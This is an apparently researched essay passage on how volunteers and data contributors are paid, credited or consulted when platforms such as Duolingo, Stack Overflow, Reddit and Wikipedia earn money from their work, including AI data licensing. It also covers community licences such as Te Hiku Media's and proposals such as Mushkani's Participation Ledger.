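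The court dismissed the bloggers' claim in March 2012. Balasubramani (2012), in *Lawsuit From Huffington Post Unpaid Contributors Gets the Boot*, quotes its finding that the bloggers had acted "with eyes wide open" and that the exchange had happened "exactly as advertised". An appeals court upheld the dismissal that December. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Smacks Down Unpaid HuffPo Bloggers* (2012), which is openly scornful of the bloggers, adds that they had taken none of the investors' risk.

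The bloggers also alleged that the site hid the number of page views and didn't tell them that each writer's exposure was shrinking as it published more articles. If so, the exposure they got as a reward was losing value, as AOL's free accounts had, and only the company could see by how much. The court rejected this claim because the law they sued under protects consumers, and the site hadn't misled its readers. That ruling didn't settle whether the site had treated its writers fairly.

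The bloggers had a weaker case than AOL's volunteers because they had no shifts or assignments and could stop whenever they liked. According to CJR, the danger is greater for writers in general, since websites that pay nothing can push down what other writers earn. A blogger with a book to sell may benefit from writing a free article, while a freelance journalist loses a commission.

### Duolingo's course builders

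In 2013, Duolingo began letting volunteers build courses for its language-learning service. The company was co-founded by Luis von Ahn, who also created the ESP Game. More than 1,000 people took part, and Duolingo credits them with courses that wouldn't otherwise exist, including Navajo, Hawaiian, Welsh and Irish. It hadn't promised them money. The volunteers wanted people to learn their languages for free, and people did.

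Duolingo announced in March 2021 (the date given by the fan site Fandom) that it would pay for all future course content. It said that unpaid work no longer felt fair because it now made money from the courses, and that it couldn't reasonably impose its strict deadlines and templates on volunteers. AOL, by contrast, had imposed shifts on its volunteers.

Duolingo created a $4 million award fund for past volunteers and invited them to apply for part-time paid work. The average award must have been less than $4,000, for what could be years of work in the evenings. Four months later, the company listed on the stock market at a valuation of about $3.7 billion, roughly a thousand times the size of the fund. The volunteers hadn't sued, though, and might well have lost if they had, given the Huffington Post ruling.

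The move to paid staff disadvantaged small languages. Volunteers who love Welsh will keep improving a Welsh course whether or not it makes money, but a company has to decide whether the course is worth an employee's time. In 2023 Duolingo stopped developing its Welsh course to concentrate on more popular languages. Paid work can also disappear. In 2025 von Ahn announced that Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do.

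### The Stack Overflow protest

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced a deal that gave OpenAI access to its questions and answers. Santy and colleagues report that some users altered or deleted their posts to hinder AI training, and that this led to bans. One user said that moderators restored his answers within an hour and suspended his account for a week.

Legally, the protesters had a weak case. They had posted under a Creative Commons licence that they couldn't withdraw. It allows commercial use if the user credits the author and shares any adaptation under the same terms. Whether a language model counts as an adaptation is still disputed. Deleting answers was also unlikely to achieve much, because ChatGPT had already been trained on the site and copies were easy to find.

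The volunteers' moral complaint was stronger. Stack Overflow had always been a business, but it had earned money by bringing people to the answers, so its interests and the volunteers' roughly matched. Now it could also earn money from a product that gave people less reason to visit. Santy and colleagues argue that such exchanges depend on trust, which can break down when a company passes people's data to a third party and gives nothing back. OpenAI agreed to credit Stack Overflow in ChatGPT, though a link brings few readers.

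Santy and colleagues also link the protest to the site's later decline. The protest may have contributed, but the number of questions had been falling fast since ChatGPT's release, and most people who stopped asking had probably never heard of the deal.

### Who receives the licensing money

Before its stock market listing in March 2024, Reddit told investors that it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. The people who wrote the posts get no share of this money, and neither do the volunteers who moderate the forums. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the time, so an equal split would have given each user less than $3.

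Reddit let some active users and moderators buy shares at the listing price of $34. The shares closed at about $50 on the first day, so someone who invested $1,000 could have made almost $500. That is far more than an equal share of the licensing income, but a moderator without savings gained nothing from the offer.

The Wikimedia Foundation also charges large companies for a fast, reliable supply of Wikipedia's content, though they are free to copy it under its open licence. The service, Wikimedia Enterprise, brought in about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, less than 2% of the foundation's income, and more AI companies have signed up since. The foundation keeps the money, and editors aren't paid for their edits.

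The exploitation argument is weaker here than at Reddit because the foundation has no shareholders and spends its income on the project the editors chose to support. If Wikipedia's roughly 123,000 regular contributors split the $3.4 million equally, each would get about $28. Many would probably rather have better software. They might still object to how the foundation spends the money, since a non-profit can pay its managers well while volunteers do most of the writing.

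### What contributors say they want

Surveys suggest that creators care a great deal about permission. The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025, drew online responses from more than 10,000 people and organisations. Of these, 88% chose the option to require licences in all cases. Only 3% chose the government's preferred option, which would have let developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. The respondents don't represent everyone who has written something online, because they chose to take part and creative organisations had encouraged their members to respond.

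The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Requiring licences combines consent with the chance of payment, so the 88% may want either or both. Most of the Australian authors in Liang and colleagues' survey would refuse any sum for their existing work, which suggests that control matters more to them than money. Loakman and Lin's respondents also wanted explicit consent, but they didn't have to choose between consent and anything else.

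A more useful survey would offer real alternatives, such as $50 with no right to refuse, credit without money, or a vote on how a shared fund spends its income. It would also include people who don't write for a living. A novelist who refuses to license her books is protecting her income and her style, but someone who once explained how to unblock a sink may only want a company to ask first, or may not care.

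### Licences held by a community

If individual shares come to a few dollars, contributors may gain more by controlling their data as a group. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, did this with Māori-language recordings. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, reading sentences aloud so that Te Hiku could build speech recognition software.

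Te Hiku keeps such data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. It looks after the recordings for the people they came from and doesn't claim to own them. Others can use them only for projects that respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori people. Anyone who wants to use the recordings has to ask first, whereas a Creative Commons licence gives everyone the same permission in advance.

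Te Hiku turned down an American company that offered $45 an hour for Māori speech. If that rate applied to recorded hours, 300 hours would have brought in about $13,500, or a little over $5 for each speaker. By refusing, Te Hiku kept the chance to build its own tools and to decide who else could do so. The speakers gave up very little money, although even a small payment might have mattered more in a poorer community.

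Under this kind of licence, somebody has to judge each request and pay for lawyers if a company breaks the terms. A student abroad who wants to study the language can't simply download the data. The licence also covers only the data the guardian holds, so companies can still use recordings from elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori that it had collected from the web.

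A guardian also represents people who may not have chosen it. Te Hiku belongs to five tribes in the far north, but people speak Māori all over the country. Te Hiku has broadcast in Māori for many years, which gives other speakers reason to trust it. A new organisation claiming to represent a language would have no such record.

### The Ubuntu critique of individual payment

In *I Participate, Therefore We Benefit*, Farao, van Riel and colleagues (2026) discuss design research in poor African communities, where researchers run interviews and workshops. They criticise the habit of paying each person for each session, drawing on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summed up as "A person is a person through other persons." Organisers who collect AI data in these communities face similar choices.

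In one project in Cape Town, Farao and colleagues noticed that the same people kept returning, many of them unemployed. In another project, in a rural area, a researcher fell ill and postponed a workshop, and a participant who had counted on the money asked what to do now. Payment had turned a supposed partnership into irregular work, and the researchers into employers who offered no security.

One proposal is to pay participants for the time they set aside, even if the session is cancelled or their answers are short, and to let them help decide what form the payment takes. For annotators, paying for time set aside would cover the hours that many now spend waiting for tasks. This is harder to do online, because people could sign up under several names and do nothing.

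Where paying individuals is impractical, Farao and colleagues suggest helping the whole group. A team in Ghana planned to spend almost two months in a community of more than 2,000 people and could not afford to pay everyone it interviewed. With the community leaders' agreement, the team taught at an understaffed local school instead. This helped far more families than a few cash payments would have, but an older person who gave a long interview and had no children at the school might have got nothing in return.

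Farao and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism. If participants ask for cash and the researchers insist on a community data server, the researchers are again deciding what is good for poor people. Farao and colleagues also warn about group funds, citing research on African carbon markets in which some community funds lacked transparency and a local leader could control the money. They therefore leave each community to choose democratically between cash, shared benefits and a mixture.

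Their evidence consists of nine researchers' reflections on their own projects. They acknowledge that participants should judge the proposals too. Participants who needed the workshop money might prefer regular wages to a new way of thinking about payment. Miceli and colleagues' Data Workers' Inquiry shows that individuals can be paid without taking control away from them. Between 2023 and 2025, it paid 25 data workers to investigate their own workplaces. The workers chose the questions and produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts and films, which they own and are credited for. The inquiry was a small research project, and a company building a commercial model would be less willing to give up ownership.

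### A ledger that turns contributions into claims

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a record called a Participation Ledger, mainly for AI systems that public bodies use. Suppose a city shows residents computer-generated pictures of a planned park, and the residents notice that the pictures keep leaving out wheelchair access to the paths. The ledger records their complaint, what they have consented to and how they will be paid. When the developer fixes the fault, the ledger records the change and links it to a test, such as a set of prompts with instructions for scoring the pictures.

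The developer repeats the test on each new version. If the residents' test catches the fault again, they earn credits. An authorised representative can also issue a voucher to ask the city to stop using the feature until the developer has fixed it. After a normal workshop, the residents would receive only thanks and perhaps a gift card, but under this arrangement they would have a continuing claim.

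A credit has no fixed value, so a contract has to set one. If the city paid $200 each time a test caught a fault, and the workshop's test caught three in a year, its 20 members would share $600, or $30 each. The right to stop a bad feature might matter more to them than the money. The city would have to agree to both, because the ledger has no legal force of its own.

The ledger records only which changes the developer says it made in response to which contributions, so no one has to measure how much a contribution changed a model's parameters, which is difficult. This can work for a complaint or a test, but not for one forum post among trillions of words. A developer who wants to save money also has a reason to leave contributions out of the ledger.

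Mushkani studied the public documents of four urban AI projects and found that only one clearly reported its payment terms. None fully specified how contributions had led to changes. Better records are needed, but nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public service. Mushkani warns that it could expose people who complain, lead others to submit poor work for credits, and burden small community groups with paperwork. Pseudonyms, credits for whole groups and limits on earnings would reduce some of these risks but would add rules to administer.

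A representative also has to hold the vouchers. If the city picks that person, it may choose someone who rarely objects, while an open election may attract only the few residents with time for meetings. The problem is worse for people who have never met. Wikipedia's editors already vote on their affairs, but the millions who have posted on Reddit have no body that could accept a payment or refuse a deal for them. An ambassador who is good at recruiting translators has no mandate to license a language for everyone who speaks it. Contributors could elect representatives for fixed terms, publish what each fund spends and let members take their share in cash, but the people organising this would probably be unpaid.
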